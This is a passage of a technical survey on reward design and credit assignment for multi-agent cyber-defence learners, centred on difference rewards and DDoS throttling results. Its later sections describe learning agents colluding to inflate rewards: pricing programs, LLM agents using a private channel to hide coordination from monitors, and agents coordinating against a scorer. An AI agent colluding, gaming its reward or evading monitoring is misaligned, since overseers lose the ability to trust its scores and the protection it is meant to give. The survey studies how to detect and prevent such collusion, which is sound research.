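Backups give 12 − 0 − 0 = 12, dependent guards give 12 − 12 − 12 = −12, and two inspectors in the ten-subnet example give 4 − 2 − 2 = 0. A positive result therefore indicates redundancy, and a negative one indicates dependence. Testing every pair takes 45 extra episodes for 10 agents and 190 for 20, not counting repeats to average out luck. The test misses larger groups of backups. If any one of three guards can hold the gateway, removing two changes nothing, so the designer should also try removing all the agents that could do a given job at once.

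| What the designer finds | Suggested credit | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Little interaction | D | Use the same random draws in each rerun |
| Redundancy | D, with guards that sometimes fail in the simulation | Update backups in turn |
| Dependence between agents that already cooperate | D | Don't add up the credits |
| Dependence between similar agents that never start | D++, then D | Check that G rises along with the rewards |
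| Dependence between agents with different skills | D with a competent stand-in, or D++ with learned partner types | Test the final team without stand-ins |
| A need to divide the result of a finished team | Shapley value: exact for up to about 10 agents, sampled for more | Don't use it to train overlapping agents |

All of these rows assume a simulator that the designer can reset. If the designer has only recorded episodes, the main alternative is a learned reward model with terms for combinations of actions. If both guards act in every recording, the designer can't tell which version of the example applies, because G is 12 in both. The designer needs some episodes in which one guard was absent, for example during maintenance, and should treat the model's credit for that guard as a guess until they are available.

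## Comparing the reward schemes on network defence tasks

A fair comparison of reward schemes keeps the task, the learning algorithm and the final measure the same. Kleanthis Malialis and his colleagues made such comparisons between 2013 and 2015, on a task in which learning agents on routers protect a server from a flood of traffic.

### Dropping traffic during a flood

In a *distributed denial-of-service attack* (DDoS), the attacker takes control of many machines and makes them send so much traffic to one server that it can no longer serve its real users. Individual packets look much like those from real users, so a filter cannot easily tell them apart. But routers closer to the senders can discard some of the traffic before it reaches the server.

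In *Multiagent Router Throttling*, Malialis and Kudenko (2013) put a reinforcement learning agent on each of several such routers. The agent observes how much traffic for the server has recently reached its router and chooses one of ten drop rates, from 0 to 90 percent in steps of 10. It cannot choose 100 percent because some of the traffic is probably legitimate, and blocking it all would help the attacker.

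Every agent received the same reward. If the server's load was above its limit, the reward was −1. Otherwise, it was the share of legitimate traffic that reached the server, from 0 to 1. In his thesis, Malialis (2014), in *Distributed Reinforcement Learning for Network Intrusion Response*, made the penalty gradual. For a server with limit U, the collective score became

- the share of legitimate traffic that arrives, if the load is at most U,
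- −load/(2U), if the load is between U and 2U,
- −1, if the load is 2U or more.

The gradual penalty lets D reward an agent that reduces an overload without ending it. Suppose the limit is 12 megabits per second (Mbit/s), 20 are arriving, and 22 would arrive if one agent stopped dropping traffic. With the flat penalty, G is −1 in both cases, so D is 0 even though the agent is helping. With the gradual penalty, D is −20/24 + 22/24, or about +0.08.

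### Six designs

Malialis, Devlin and Kudenko (2014), in *Coordinated Team Learning and Difference Rewards for Distributed Intrusion Response*, tested three designs, each with and without D:

- *Shared reward*: every agent receives G.
- *Shared reward with messages*: every agent receives G, but routers nearer the server send it their load readings, so it observes four loads instead of one.
- *Team reward*: the agents keep the messages but work in teams, each with a leader router. The leader treats the flood as a smaller attack on itself, with a limit of U divided by the number of teams. Teammates share a score, which is the fraction of their own legitimate traffic that gets through. They receive the penalty only if both the leader and the server are above their limits.

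The team reward is easier to learn from, because an agent shares its score with five teammates instead of the whole network. But it is not fully factored, because a team below its own limit is not penalised even when the server is overloaded. The team can therefore gain by letting more traffic through, which makes the overload worse. Calculating D from the team reward does not fix this.

### A calculation with invented traffic

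Suppose three routers protect a server with a limit of 12 Mbit/s. The traffic figures are invented.

| Router | Legitimate traffic | Attack traffic | Drop rate | Legitimate traffic that arrives | Attack traffic that arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 18 | 90% | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 0% | 4 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 0 | 50% | 2 | 0 |

The load is 8, so the server is safe. Of the 10 units of legitimate traffic, 6.2 arrive, so G is 0.62. Under the shared reward, all three agents receive 0.62, including C, which discards half its customers' traffic for no benefit.

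To calculate D, the designer replaces one agent's drop rate with a default and recalculates G. The table compares defaults of 0 percent and 90 percent.

| Router | G with a 0% default | D | G with a 90% default | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.00 | +1.62 | 0.62 | 0 |
| B | 0.62 | 0 | 0.26 | +0.36 |
| C | 0.82 | −0.20 | 0.46 | +0.16 |

If C stops dropping traffic, its D rises by 0.20 under either default, the same as the rise in G. But the two defaults credit agents for different things. With the 0 percent default, D measures what an agent's throttling achieves, so A gets most of the credit for keeping the server running. The 90 percent default removes most of the router's traffic, so B gets credit for the customers who happen to be behind it and A gets none. A designer who used D to compare agents at different routers would draw opposite conclusions depending on the default.

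The York studies used both defaults. The 2014 conference paper sets the default to 90 percent without giving a reason, perhaps because this is the closest available action to removing the router. In his thesis, Malialis tested several defaults with 30 agents and found that 0 percent clearly worked best. The journal article, *Distributed reinforcement learning for adaptive and robust network intrusion response* (2015), also uses 0 percent. Neither the thesis nor the article explains why 0 percent works better. Any fixed default keeps D factored, so 0 percent presumably makes the signal easier for the agents to learn from.

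### Results with up to 1,002 agents

In the larger experiments, each team had six agents and 12 machines sending traffic. Each machine had a 0.6 probability of being a legitimate user, who sent up to 1 Mbit/s, and was otherwise an attacker, who sent 2.5 to 6 Mbit/s. With 102 agents, total traffic works out at about 408 Mbit/s on average, against a limit of 206 Mbit/s. The agents learned from scratch during the attack, and Malialis averaged the results over 500 simulated networks.

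He also tested AIMD (additive increase, multiplicative decrease), a 2005 throttling method that involves no learning. The server sends all the routers the same traffic cap, cuts the cap sharply when overloaded, and raises it slowly when its load falls below a lower limit.

| Method | Legitimate traffic delivered with 102 agents | Effect of network size |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | 46% | Fell by 26 points between 12 and 102 agents |
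| AIMD | 76% | Not part of this test |
| Team reward | 81% | Varied by 0.7 points up to 1,002 agents |
| D from the shared reward | 88% | Varied by 1.2 points up to 1,002 agents |
| D from the team reward | 90% | Varied by 1.9 points up to 1,002 agents |

The small variation means that the last three methods also delivered within two points of these figures with 30 and 54 agents. For example, D from the team reward delivered about 88 percent with 30 agents. The table omits the designs with messages, which Malialis dropped from these tests. Messages made agents on D perform worse. They helped agents on the shared reward, but only after about 5,000 steps.

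The shared reward did very badly, with the trained agents delivering only about half the legitimate traffic. About as much would arrive if every router dropped slightly more than half its traffic, which would bring the average flood below the limit. With 102 agents, each router carries about 1 percent of the legitimate traffic, so its drop rate changes G by at most about 0.01 while the server stays below its limit. When other agents' experiments push the server over the limit, G falls by more than 0.5, so an agent can hardly detect its own effect.

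### Learning speed

A defence that learns during an attack has to learn quickly. Malialis cites a 2013 industry report in which 88 percent of DDoS attacks lasted less than an hour. The table shows how long the two team methods took with 102 agents. These times are based on steps of 100 to 200 milliseconds, roughly the round-trip time for a message between the server and a router.

| Reward | Steps to match AIMD | Steps to reach its best result | Estimated time to its best result |
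|---|---|---|---|
| Team reward | 3,000 | 7,000 | 12–23 minutes |
| D from the team reward | 200 | 2,000 | 3–7 minutes |

AIMD reaches its best result within a few seconds, so it protects users better at the start. Both learning methods also brought the load below the limit within 20 steps, then spent the remaining time learning which routers should drop less.

When agents use D, teams mainly speed up learning. With 504 and 1,002 agents, those trained on D from the team reward took about 500 steps to reach the point of delivering 80 percent of legitimate traffic, compared with about 1,000 steps for those trained on D from the shared reward. The difference in their final performance was small.

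Malialis also varied team size, dividing 18 agents into between 2 and 18 teams and computing D from the team reward. Learning was fastest with 18 teams of one agent, where the reward is almost local. But networks with 9 or more teams ended up delivering less legitimate traffic than those with 2 to 6, because localised rewards discouraged coordination. Every team size still outperformed AIMD.

### Why the agents beat a common cap

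A single case from the thesis, with 12 agents, shows where AIMD loses legitimate traffic. It delivered 70 percent, compared with 80 percent for the team reward, 90 percent for D from the team reward and 94 percent for the best possible choice of drop rates. Two routers illustrate the difference:

| Router | Legitimate traffic (Mbit/s) | Attack traffic (Mbit/s) | Dropped by AIMD | Dropped with the team reward | Dropped with D |
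|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R10 | 0.62 | 3.50 | 46% | 10% | 0% |
| R2 | 0 | 5.26 | 57% | 80% | 90% |

AIMD applies the same cap to both routers because it uses only their total traffic. The learning agents can treat the routers differently because their reward depends on how much legitimate traffic arrives.

The advantage over AIMD also held under harder conditions. When about a quarter of the 102 agents failed and their routers forwarded nothing, the rest relearned and delivered 75 percent, 11 points more than AIMD. When Malialis added random errors to the routers' traffic readings, the lead over AIMD grew from 14 to 17 points, and performance fell less with D than with the shared or team reward. The attackers hardest to stop each sent no more traffic than an ordinary user. Against them, D from the team reward delivered only 69 percent, because an agent that observes only traffic volume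 cannot distinguish them from ordinary users.

### Training before the attack

Agents can also train in advance on many simulated attacks and learn one policy for all of them. Malialis trained 30 agents this way for 100,000 episodes. The team reward with messages did best, and adding D made the result slightly worse, possibly because such long training averages out much of the noise that D removes. Messages are also more useful here because they help an agent recognise which kind of attack it faces.

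The two kinds of training work well together. When agents faced an attack with policies learned in advance and continued learning with D, they matched AIMD from the start and soon overtook it. A designer could do the same with other defensive agents if the simulated attacks are reasonably close to the real one.

### Adding prior knowledge to D

Good starting policies are one way to give agents prior knowledge. Another is *potential-based reward shaping*, which adds a bonus for moving to a more promising situation. The designer writes a function Φ that rates each situation s, and an agent that moves from s to s′ receives an extra

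γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount applied to rewards one step later. For a defensive agent, Φ could be minus the number of machines the attacker holds. With γ = 1, evicting the intruder from one machine then earns 1 point, and losing the machine again deducts 1. A flat bonus for every eviction would instead reward an agent for letting the intruder back in so that it could evict it again.

Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues (2014), in *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, combined this method with D in two ways:

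- *DRiP* adds the shaping bonus to D, using a function Φ that the designer writes.
- *CaP* adds the bonus to G and uses the score without agent i as Φ, so the designer doesn't have to write one.

Potential-based shaping does not change a game's Nash equilibria, although it can change which one the agents reach. CaP therefore keeps the equilibria of G, while DRiP keeps those of D, which can differ from G's.

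Devlin and colleagues first tested these rewards on 100 agents choosing between five sections of a beach, each of which is best with seven visitors. DRiP converged 23.8 times faster than D alone, but its Φ was based on a nearly optimal plan that assigned each agent to a section. With a misleading Φ, the agents ended up performing worse than with D alone. CaP consistently outperformed G.

In a second task, four agents explored a grid to observe four points of interest. On a 100 by 100 grid, rewarding each agent for its own observations worked better than D, probably because the agents seldom got in one another's way and this local reward was easy to learn from. DRiP did best, scoring 196 percent more than D with a Φ that only encouraged agents to leave the centre. Neither task involved network defence, but Malialis and colleagues classify the agents that started with trained policies as an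 instance of DRiP, because starting an agent with useful action values is equivalent to this kind of shaping.

### How far the router results carry over

The 2013 study used ns-2, a detailed network simulator, but trained only three agents. The comparisons with up to 1,002 agents used an abstract emulator that models traffic entering and leaving the network but not its internal workings. All the large networks were trees with identical team structures. Malialis argues that the method also works on other layouts, since the teams can form a tree on top of the physical network, but he did not test this.

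The reward also requires information that a real operator would have to estimate. G depends on how much legitimate traffic arrives, and an agent needs to know how much of it reaches its own router to calculate D. Malialis suggests estimating this from customers' past behaviour or from addresses seen before the attack. With exact figures for every router, a central program could set good drop rates without learning, by admitting traffic first from the routers with the highest legitimate share. The designer should therefore test the agents with biased estimates, such as counting every new customer as an attacker.

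Calculating D is also much easier here than in most defence tasks. A dropped packet affects only the current step, so an agent can work out the counterfactual by arithmetic, without rerunning the episode. For the same reason, the sum of an agent's D values over an attack would be a sound fitness measure for evolution, although the York agents used reinforcement learning instead. Neither method works against an intruder that stays on a machine and spreads.

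### Rewards in CAGE Challenge 4 and other recent work

CAGE Challenge 4 has this kind of intruder. *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense* (2024), which introduced H-MARL, lists the shared reward as one of the features that make the simulator hard to learn in, because each agent protects a different part of the network. The score also includes penalties from the contractor network, which no agent can defend, and these add more noise for an agent learning from the shared reward.

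Dudman and Bull (2025), in *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks*, replaced the shared reward during training because their agents needed a more specific signal. Each agent's reward was the change in the health of its own part of the network since the previous step, with health based on the attacker's sessions and the reliability of services. They also gave the agents a new way to represent the network, a shorter list of actions, and code that makes them wait for an action to finish. Comparing this whole system with an ordinary agent therefore cannot isolate the effect of the reward.

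Without discounting, a reward based on changes in health doesn't penalize an agent for leaving an intruder in place for hundreds of steps before evicting it, because the changes over an episode add up to the final health minus the starting health. Discounting restores the incentive to act quickly. If each step reduces the value of later rewards by 1 percent, losing a point of health and recovering it 5 steps later lowers the agent's return by about 0.05, while recovering it 390 steps later lowers the return by about 0.98.

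Published scores are a poor substitute for a controlled comparison. Rice and colleagues examined five tables comparing CAGE Challenge 4 results, and none included all the details needed to make its numbers comparable. Bates and colleagues ran controlled tests of rewards, but they used a single defender, so the tests could not show how well a reward scheme assigns credit between agents.

Outside network defence, D beat both the local and the shared reward in Moghaddasi's wildfire experiments. The learning algorithm in those experiments adds later rewards to each action's return, so an agent that moves towards the fire still gets credit for fighting it afterwards. This partly makes up for measuring D over a single step.

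*Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) found the opposite. In its system, several agents each describe one region of a medical image, and another agent combines their text into a report. Rewarding the regional agents by D gave slightly worse clinical results than a shared reward. To calculate D, the system removed one agent's text, which gave the combining agent a kind of input it had not trained on. D therefore also depended on how well that agent handled the missing text. The same could happen with defenders that rely on one another's warnings, so a designer should train them on episodes with missing messages before using D.

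A controlled test in CAGE Challenge 4 would train the same agents on local, shared and difference rewards and evaluate every team on G. Each reward would get the same number of simulated steps, counting the reruns that D requires. Rice and colleagues found a 127-point spread between KEEP's three training runs, which suggests a standard deviation of roughly 75 points. At that level of variation, the test would need about 18 runs per reward for a 50-point difference to equal two standard errors.

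## Finding and preventing collusion

Comparing average scores can miss *collusion*, where two or more agents act in ways that raise their rewards together without improving protection. D allows collusion because factoredness covers only changes by one agent at a time. When two agents change together, both can receive higher rewards while G falls.

### A prisoner's dilemma at the gateway

In the two-guard example, a secure gateway is worth 12 points. Suppose each guard works properly in 90 percent of episodes, the two fail independently, and guarding carries no penalty. A guard can follow one of two policies. An *independent* guard finds and blocks the intruder's connections by itself. A *dependent* guard blocks a connection only after its partner confirms that it is hostile, so it achieves nothing when its partner fails.

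| Guards | G | D of each | Sum of D | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both independent | 11.88 | 1.08 | 2.16 | 5.94 |
| One independent, one dependent | 10.8 | 10.8 and 0 | 10.8 | 10.8 and 0 |
| Both dependent | 9.72 | 9.72 | 19.44 | 4.86 |

Two independent guards are the imperfect backups described earlier, and each has a D of 1.08. They lose the gateway only when both fail, in 1 percent of episodes, so G averages 0.99 × 12 = 11.88. Two dependent guards hold the gateway only when both work, in 81 percent of episodes. G drops to 9.72, but removing either guard would reduce it to zero, so each has a D of 9.72. In the mixed pair, the gateway holds whenever the independent guard works, and that guard gets all the credit.

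A guard earns 1.08 more by being independent, whatever its partner does, and G rises by the same amount, so D gives each guard the right incentive. But becoming independent also lowers the partner's D by 9.72. Each guard earns nine times as much when both are dependent as when both are independent, even though the gateway falls in 19 percent of episodes instead of 1 percent.

This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Here the guards' cooperation harms the network, so the designer wants them to defect.

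The Shapley values of the two guards add up to G, so the guards can't both gain by making the gateway less secure. In a larger team, a few agents can still gain at the others' expense, because G limits only the team's total reward. The Shapley value also rewards unnecessary guards.

### What links the guards' choices

Two guards that learn separately, each from its own D, should both become independent, and they can collude only if something links one guard's choice to the other's.

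In a team of clones, both guards inherit the same mutation, so one that makes either guard dependent makes both dependent and raises each guard's D from 1.08 to 9.72. An evolutionary search that copied clonal teams in proportion to D would give the dependent policy nine times as many copies. RL with one shared policy is less prone to this, because the usual update scores each guard's actions by that guard's own D and ignores their effect on the partner's D.

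Dependent policies can spread even when partners are only partly related. Being dependent lowers a guard's own D by 1.08 and raises its partner's by 9.72, so by Hamilton's rule these policies spread once relatedness exceeds 1.08/9.72, or about 0.11. Under local scores, inspectors in the ten-subnet example needed a relatedness of 0.26 to spread. A designer who keeps related policies together to help inspectors spread should not also reward those policies with D.

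Repeated play also links the guards. Suppose the same two guards meet in every episode, and each stays dependent until its partner defects, then switches to independence for good. A guard that defects gains 1.08 once and loses 8.64 in every later episode. If the guard values the next episode at δ times the current one, staying dependent is at least as good as defecting whenever δ is at least 1.08/9.72, again about 0.11. Guards that give future episodes little weight can therefore stay dependent, but only if they remember what happened in earlier episodes.

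Selecting teams on summed D favors collusion even when there is no link between the guards, because it ranks the three kinds of team in the reverse of the correct order. Selecting teams on G ranks them correctly, so a switch to mutual dependence always lowers a team's fitness. A blend of the two, (1 − a)D + aG, works for clones only if a is above 0.8.

G does not detect every version of this behaviour. Suppose both guards protect the gateway independently but give up if they notice that their partner has been replaced. They could easily recognise a do-nothing replacement that sends a constant message. G stays at 11.88 in normal episodes, but each guard's D rises to 11.88 because the counterfactual now ends in a lost gateway. Neither guard gains by defecting, since its own D doesn't depend on what it does when its partner is missing. Selection on G would neither reward nor remove these guards,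 and the network would lose its backup without any change in the score.

### The same weakness in auctions

Economists met this problem earlier, in the *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves* (VCG) mechanism. In a VCG auction, bidders report what each combination of items is worth to them, and the auctioneer chooses the allocation with the highest total reported value. A winner pays for the loss it causes the others:

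payment = best total value for the others without this bidder − the others' value in the chosen allocation

A truthful bidder therefore gains the total value with it present minus the best total value without it. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that this is the difference reward D with absence as the default. The payment makes honesty the best policy for each bidder, whatever the others report, because the subtracted term doesn't depend on what the bidder does. D is factored for the same reason.

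*The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* shows how two bidders can collude in a Vickrey auction. A government sells two radio licences. Bidder 1 wants only the pair and values it at $2 billion, while bidders 2 and 3 each value one licence at $0.5 billion. If everyone bids honestly, bidder 1 wins. If bidders 2 and 3 both claim a value of $2 billion, each wins a licence and pays nothing, because the other bidders' total reported value from the licences is $2 billion whether or not it takes part. The licences then go to bidders who value them at $1 billion in total instead of $2 billion. If only bidder 2 exaggerated, it would win but pay $1.5 billion for a licence it values at $0.5 billion.

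A single bidder can achieve the same result by entering under two names, and a defensive agent that can start helper programs could do something similar. One independent guard working alone has a D of 10.8. If it splits into one program that identifies connections and another that blocks them, both essential and both failing at the same times, each has a D of 10.8, so the pair earns 21.6 for the same work. The designer should therefore fix the list of agents that receive credit and count any helpers as part of the agent that started them.

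Green and Laffont (1979), in *On Coalition Incentive Compatibility*, studied groups deciding whether to carry out a public project and proved that no version of the mechanism resists coalitions. If a mechanism always makes the decision with the highest total value and makes honesty best for each individual, it can't also make honesty best for coalitions, even if the designer is concerned only with coalitions of one given size. However, treating each coalition as a single agent restores honesty if the designer knows who belongs to which coalition. A fixed coalition's expected gain also shrinks as the population grows, under a common form of the mechanism and the paper's assumptions about people's values.

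The second of these offers little reassurance to a designer of defensive agents, because two colluding guards can decide what happens at their gateway no matter how many agents protect the rest of the network. A small coalition rarely has that much influence over a public vote among thousands of people.

Ausubel and Milgrom also show that the weaknesses they describe disappear when every bidder treats the items as substitutes. Defenders can still collude under D without needing each other, because they choose how much to work as well as what to report. For example, two independent guards could take turns staying idle. The active guard would have a D of 10.8 and the idle one 0, so each would average 5.4 instead of the 1.08 it gets when both work, while G would fall from 11.88 to 10.8.

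### Intruders, ratings and easy attackers

Agents can also gain together when one creates work that another gets credit for doing. Suppose agent A controls a firewall and agent B evicts intruders. A's local score falls by 1 when it blocks a risky connection that its users want, and B's rises by 3 for each eviction. If A leaves the connection open, an intruder enters and does 4 points of damage before B evicts it. A gains 1 point, B gains 3, and G falls by 3. This can happen without coordination because each agent follows its own local score.

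Under D, leaving the connection open now lowers A's reward by 3. But if the intruder would have done another 6 points of damage without B, B's D rises by 6, and the sum of the two agents' D rises by 3. Selection on summed D would still favour leaving the connection open. Selection among clones that take turns in the two positions would favour it too, because each clone gains 1.5 points on average.

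Agents can also collude through ratings. If an agent's reward includes the marks its teammates give its work, two agents can give each other 10 out of 10 when 6 would be fair, and each gains 4 points without changing anything on the network. A generous mark brings the rater nothing unless the other agent returns it, so this kind of collusion again depends on clones, related policies or repeated meetings. If selection compares teammates, agents may also mark their rivals down. The designer can instead let agents report facts that the simulator can check, such as which machine they restored, and use G or D to score their work.

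An attacker and a defender can also settle into a routine that raises both their scores. Some designers evolve the two sides together so that attacks get harder as the defence improves. Suppose an attacker earns 1 point for each machine it takes and a defender earns 1 point for each machine it recovers. If taking a machine and recovering it each require five time steps, the two can repeat the cycle on the same machine ten times in a 100-step episode and earn 10 points each. If the defender blocked the attacker's way in from the start, both would score 0.

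Ficici and Pollack named such outcomes *mediocre stable states* in the late 1990s. *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination* (2025), citing their 1998 work, warns that coevolution can reach a stable equilibrium in which both sides stop innovating. Making the attacker's score the exact negative of the defender's removes the joint gain from collusion, but it doesn't guarantee progress, because an attacker population that has lost its variety may still stop producing new attacks.

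Coevolution scores are also hard to interpret. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025) explains that an individual's fitness, and even its rank, can change drastically as the opposing population drifts. A defender's rising score may therefore mean that the attackers have become weaker.

### Pricing programs that learn to collude

Most experiments on collusion between learning programs concern prices. In *tacit collusion*, firms keep prices above the competitive level without an agreement or any communication. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated two firms that set prices by Q-learning, an RL method that keeps a table of the estimated long-run value of each action in each situation. In each period, each firm observed both firms' previous prices and chose one of 15 prices. The same two firms competed until neither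 strategy had changed for 100,000 periods.

The firms consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price. On a scale where 0 is the competitive profit and 100 percent is the monopoly profit, their average gain was 70 to 90 percent, depending on how fast they learned and how much they experimented. When one firm cut its price, the other punished it for a limited time, and prices then gradually returned to their earlier level. Learning was slow, and with mid-range settings the strategies took an average of 850,000 periods to settle.

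High prices alone do not prove collusion, because programs can also overcharge when they have failed to learn anything better. Calvano and colleagues therefore checked whether each firm's strategy was a best response to the other's. At one setting with extensive experimentation, both strategies were best responses in about half the sessions, and firms that fell short lost very little. The programs also priced almost competitively when they could not sustain punishments. Programs without memory made only modest gains, and when the firms gave the next period only 35 percent of the weight of the current one, the gain fell from over 80 percent to 16 percent.

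A designer who finds two dependent guards needs to determine whether they sustain their dependence by reacting to each other or whether neither has discovered how to work alone. The designer can save the guards' state, force one of them to act independently for some episodes, and then let both resume learning. If that guard had only failed to discover the better policy, it should continue to act independently. If its partner changes its behaviour in response and both later return to dependence, collusion is more likely. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes that researchers can reset and disturb programs in ways that are impossible with human subjects.

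### Language models as sellers

Agents built on language models can reach high prices much faster than Q-learning agents. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) used agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an open-source reasoning model. Each agent saw its own prices, sales and profits but was not told how demand worked. Its instructions set its patience by telling it to maximise profit over a longer or shorter period.

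| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to past prices | 7% |
| Two short-sighted agents | About 0% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| A large and a smaller version of the model, both patient | 21% |
| A patient language-model agent and a Q-learning agent | 2% or 8% |

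The two figures in the last row are for a Q-learning agent that had stopped learning and one that was still adapting. Keppo and colleagues attribute the low prices to the two kinds of program being unable to interpret each other's signals. Mixing model sizes didn't have this effect, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. A team of defenders built on several sizes of one model may therefore be less diverse than it looks.

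*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports that agents colluded in runs of 300 periods, even though their model had only 7 billion parameters and they began by expecting competitive prices. Adding noise either made the collusion worse or had no effect.

*Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) is the closest of these studies to an evolutionary search. An optimiser repeatedly revised the agents' instructions to increase profit. The revised instructions produced more stable collusion than the originals, and the behaviour carried over to markets the optimiser had not used. The instructions included conventions such as keeping a steady relative discount and avoiding equal prices. A population of defenders could pass similar conventions from one team to the next.

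### A private channel in a cooperative team

Unlike sellers, who are rivals, defensive agents are supposed to work together. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested language-model agents on cooperative tasks such as assigning software jobs, transferring hospital patients and scheduling meetings. It gave two of the agents a private channel and compared the results with runs where all the agents used a public one.

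One measure of collusion was each agent's *regret*, or how much more it could have earned by changing only its own choice. A pair of agents had an advantage if their average regret was lower than that of the other agents. A language model also scored the agents' messages for collusion from 0 to 5.

| Result among 19 models | Ordinary instructions | Told to maximise the pair's reward |
|---|---|---|
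| The pair's advantage increased | 11 | 15 |
| The message score rose by at least 1 | 2 | 15 |

The first column is weak evidence that a private channel causes collusion. If the channel had no effect and each model were equally likely to show an increase or not, 11 or more of the 19 would show an increase about a third of the time. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of having an extra channel. The experiment provides stronger evidence about detection. Some pairs planned to collude in their messages but then chose ordinary actions, while others gained an advantage without suspicious messages, so a designer who monitors only messages or only actions will miss cases.

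An agent's position also mattered. In the hospital task, pairs that included the agent in charge of shared supplies achieved hidden goals more reliably than pairs of department agents, who had fewer actions available. The network equivalent would be a defender that controls the firewall between several zones. Auditing the private channel and checking agents' claims against shared records each significantly reduced collusion. In both experiments, the researchers had the advantage of already knowing which agents might collude.

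Agents have also coordinated against a scorer outside experiments designed to study such coordination. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents under test had coordinated in an attack, apparently to learn how their scorer worked.

### From prices to network defence

Pricing programs can collude because no seller's reward counts the customers' losses. If every defender receives the shared reward G, the defenders can gain together only by raising G, so they can collude only where G itself contains an error. Defenders rewarded by local scores, D or ratings can collude because these measures can rise for several agents while the network does worse.

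Defenders usually know less about one another than sellers do. The firms in Calvano and colleagues' simulations saw every earlier price, but a defender in CAGE Challenge 4 sees only its own zones and its teammates' short messages. In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, prices were lower when sellers had unequal data, which suggests that knowing less about one another makes collusion harder.

However, a guard's own reward can reveal how its partner is behaving. A guard's D is 12 in 9 percent of episodes when both guards are independent, and in 81 percent when both are dependent. An agent that kept a record of its rewards could notice the difference within a few episodes. A policy that starts every episode without memory can't punish a partner for what it did in the previous one, although it could still react within an episode. Language-model agents that keep notes between tasks have more scope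 to respond to a partner's past behavior.

Collusion had almost disappeared with five sellers, the number of defenders in CAGE Challenge 4. This is only partly reassuring, because a seller that stays out of a pricing arrangement can undercut the rest, whereas two guards can inflate their D without the other three taking part. The experiments show that learning programs can find and sustain such arrangements, but none used network defence, so they don't show how often defenders would.

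### Checks and remedies

The check that takes the least compute is to divide the sum of D across agents by the amount G exceeds the score with no defenders. In the two-guard example, this ratio is 0.18 for independent guards and 2 for dependent ones. If the agents already train on D, the check only requires extra episodes with no defenders. A high ratio doesn't prove collusion, because some jobs need two agents, but a ratio that rises during training while G stays flat or falls deserves investigation.

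The earlier test for redundancy and dependence, which removes both agents of a pair, helps explain a high or low ratio. The pair's D is 11.88 for independent guards, far more than their separate credits, and 9.72 for dependent guards, half their separate credits. Testing every pair in a team of five takes ten more runs for each scenario, so the designer may want to reserve the test for candidates for deployment. The removed agents' replacements should sometimes send realistic messages, because the remaining agents may recognise the usual constant message and stop working.

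The designer can also reward both guards with the pair's D, following Green and Laffont's advice to treat a known coalition as one agent. This reward is highest when both guards are independent. But it doesn't separate one guard's contribution from the other's, and the designer has to know which agents to group. The reward also becomes noisier as the group grows. When the group is the whole team, the reward is G minus a term that no agent can influence.

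Another remedy is to remove the partner's current policy from the counterfactual. To calculate A's reward, the designer subtracts the score of a frozen, competent guard working alone (10.8) instead of the score of A's actual partner. Two independent guards then receive +1.08 each, and two dependent guards receive −1.08 each. This reward still cancels the luck that both runs share, but it no longer cancels the noise from the partner's behaviour.

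Reshuffling teams breaks up arrangements that depend on meeting the same partner again. If each guard's partner is drawn at random from a population of 20, the two meet again in the next episode 5 percent of the time, below the 11 percent needed to sustain dependence by punishing a particular partner. Reshuffling also disrupts useful coordination and can favour generalists over specialists that need a matching partner. Reshuffling does not help if the whole population follows the same convention, so some partners should come from a separate training run, which roughly doubles the training time.

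The designer can make backups count in G by disabling a random guard in some episodes. If the designer does this in 20 percent of episodes, G averages 11.66 for independent guards and 7.78 for dependent ones, and the gap grows from 2.16 to 3.89. Guards that give up when their partner is missing then score lower too, provided they treat a disabled partner like a replaced one. Disabling guards works well when the designer selects teams on G, but it does not fix D. Dependent guards still earn 7.78 each under D, compared with 1.94 for independent ones, and the designer would have to disable a guard in more than 62 percent of episodes to reverse that. Disabling guards much more often than they fail in practice would also reward backups that the network doesn't need.

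For coevolved agents, the most useful check is a set of attackers that never take part in training. If the defenders improve against their current opponents but not against this set, the training attackers have probably become too easy. The set should include attackers with different aims, such as theft and disruption, and some saved from earlier generations. With noise like KEEP's, detecting a 10-point change against each of five attackers takes about 1,600 episodes per version. Once the designer starts choosing defenders by their results against these attackers, the defenders will adapt to them, and the next check will need new attackers.
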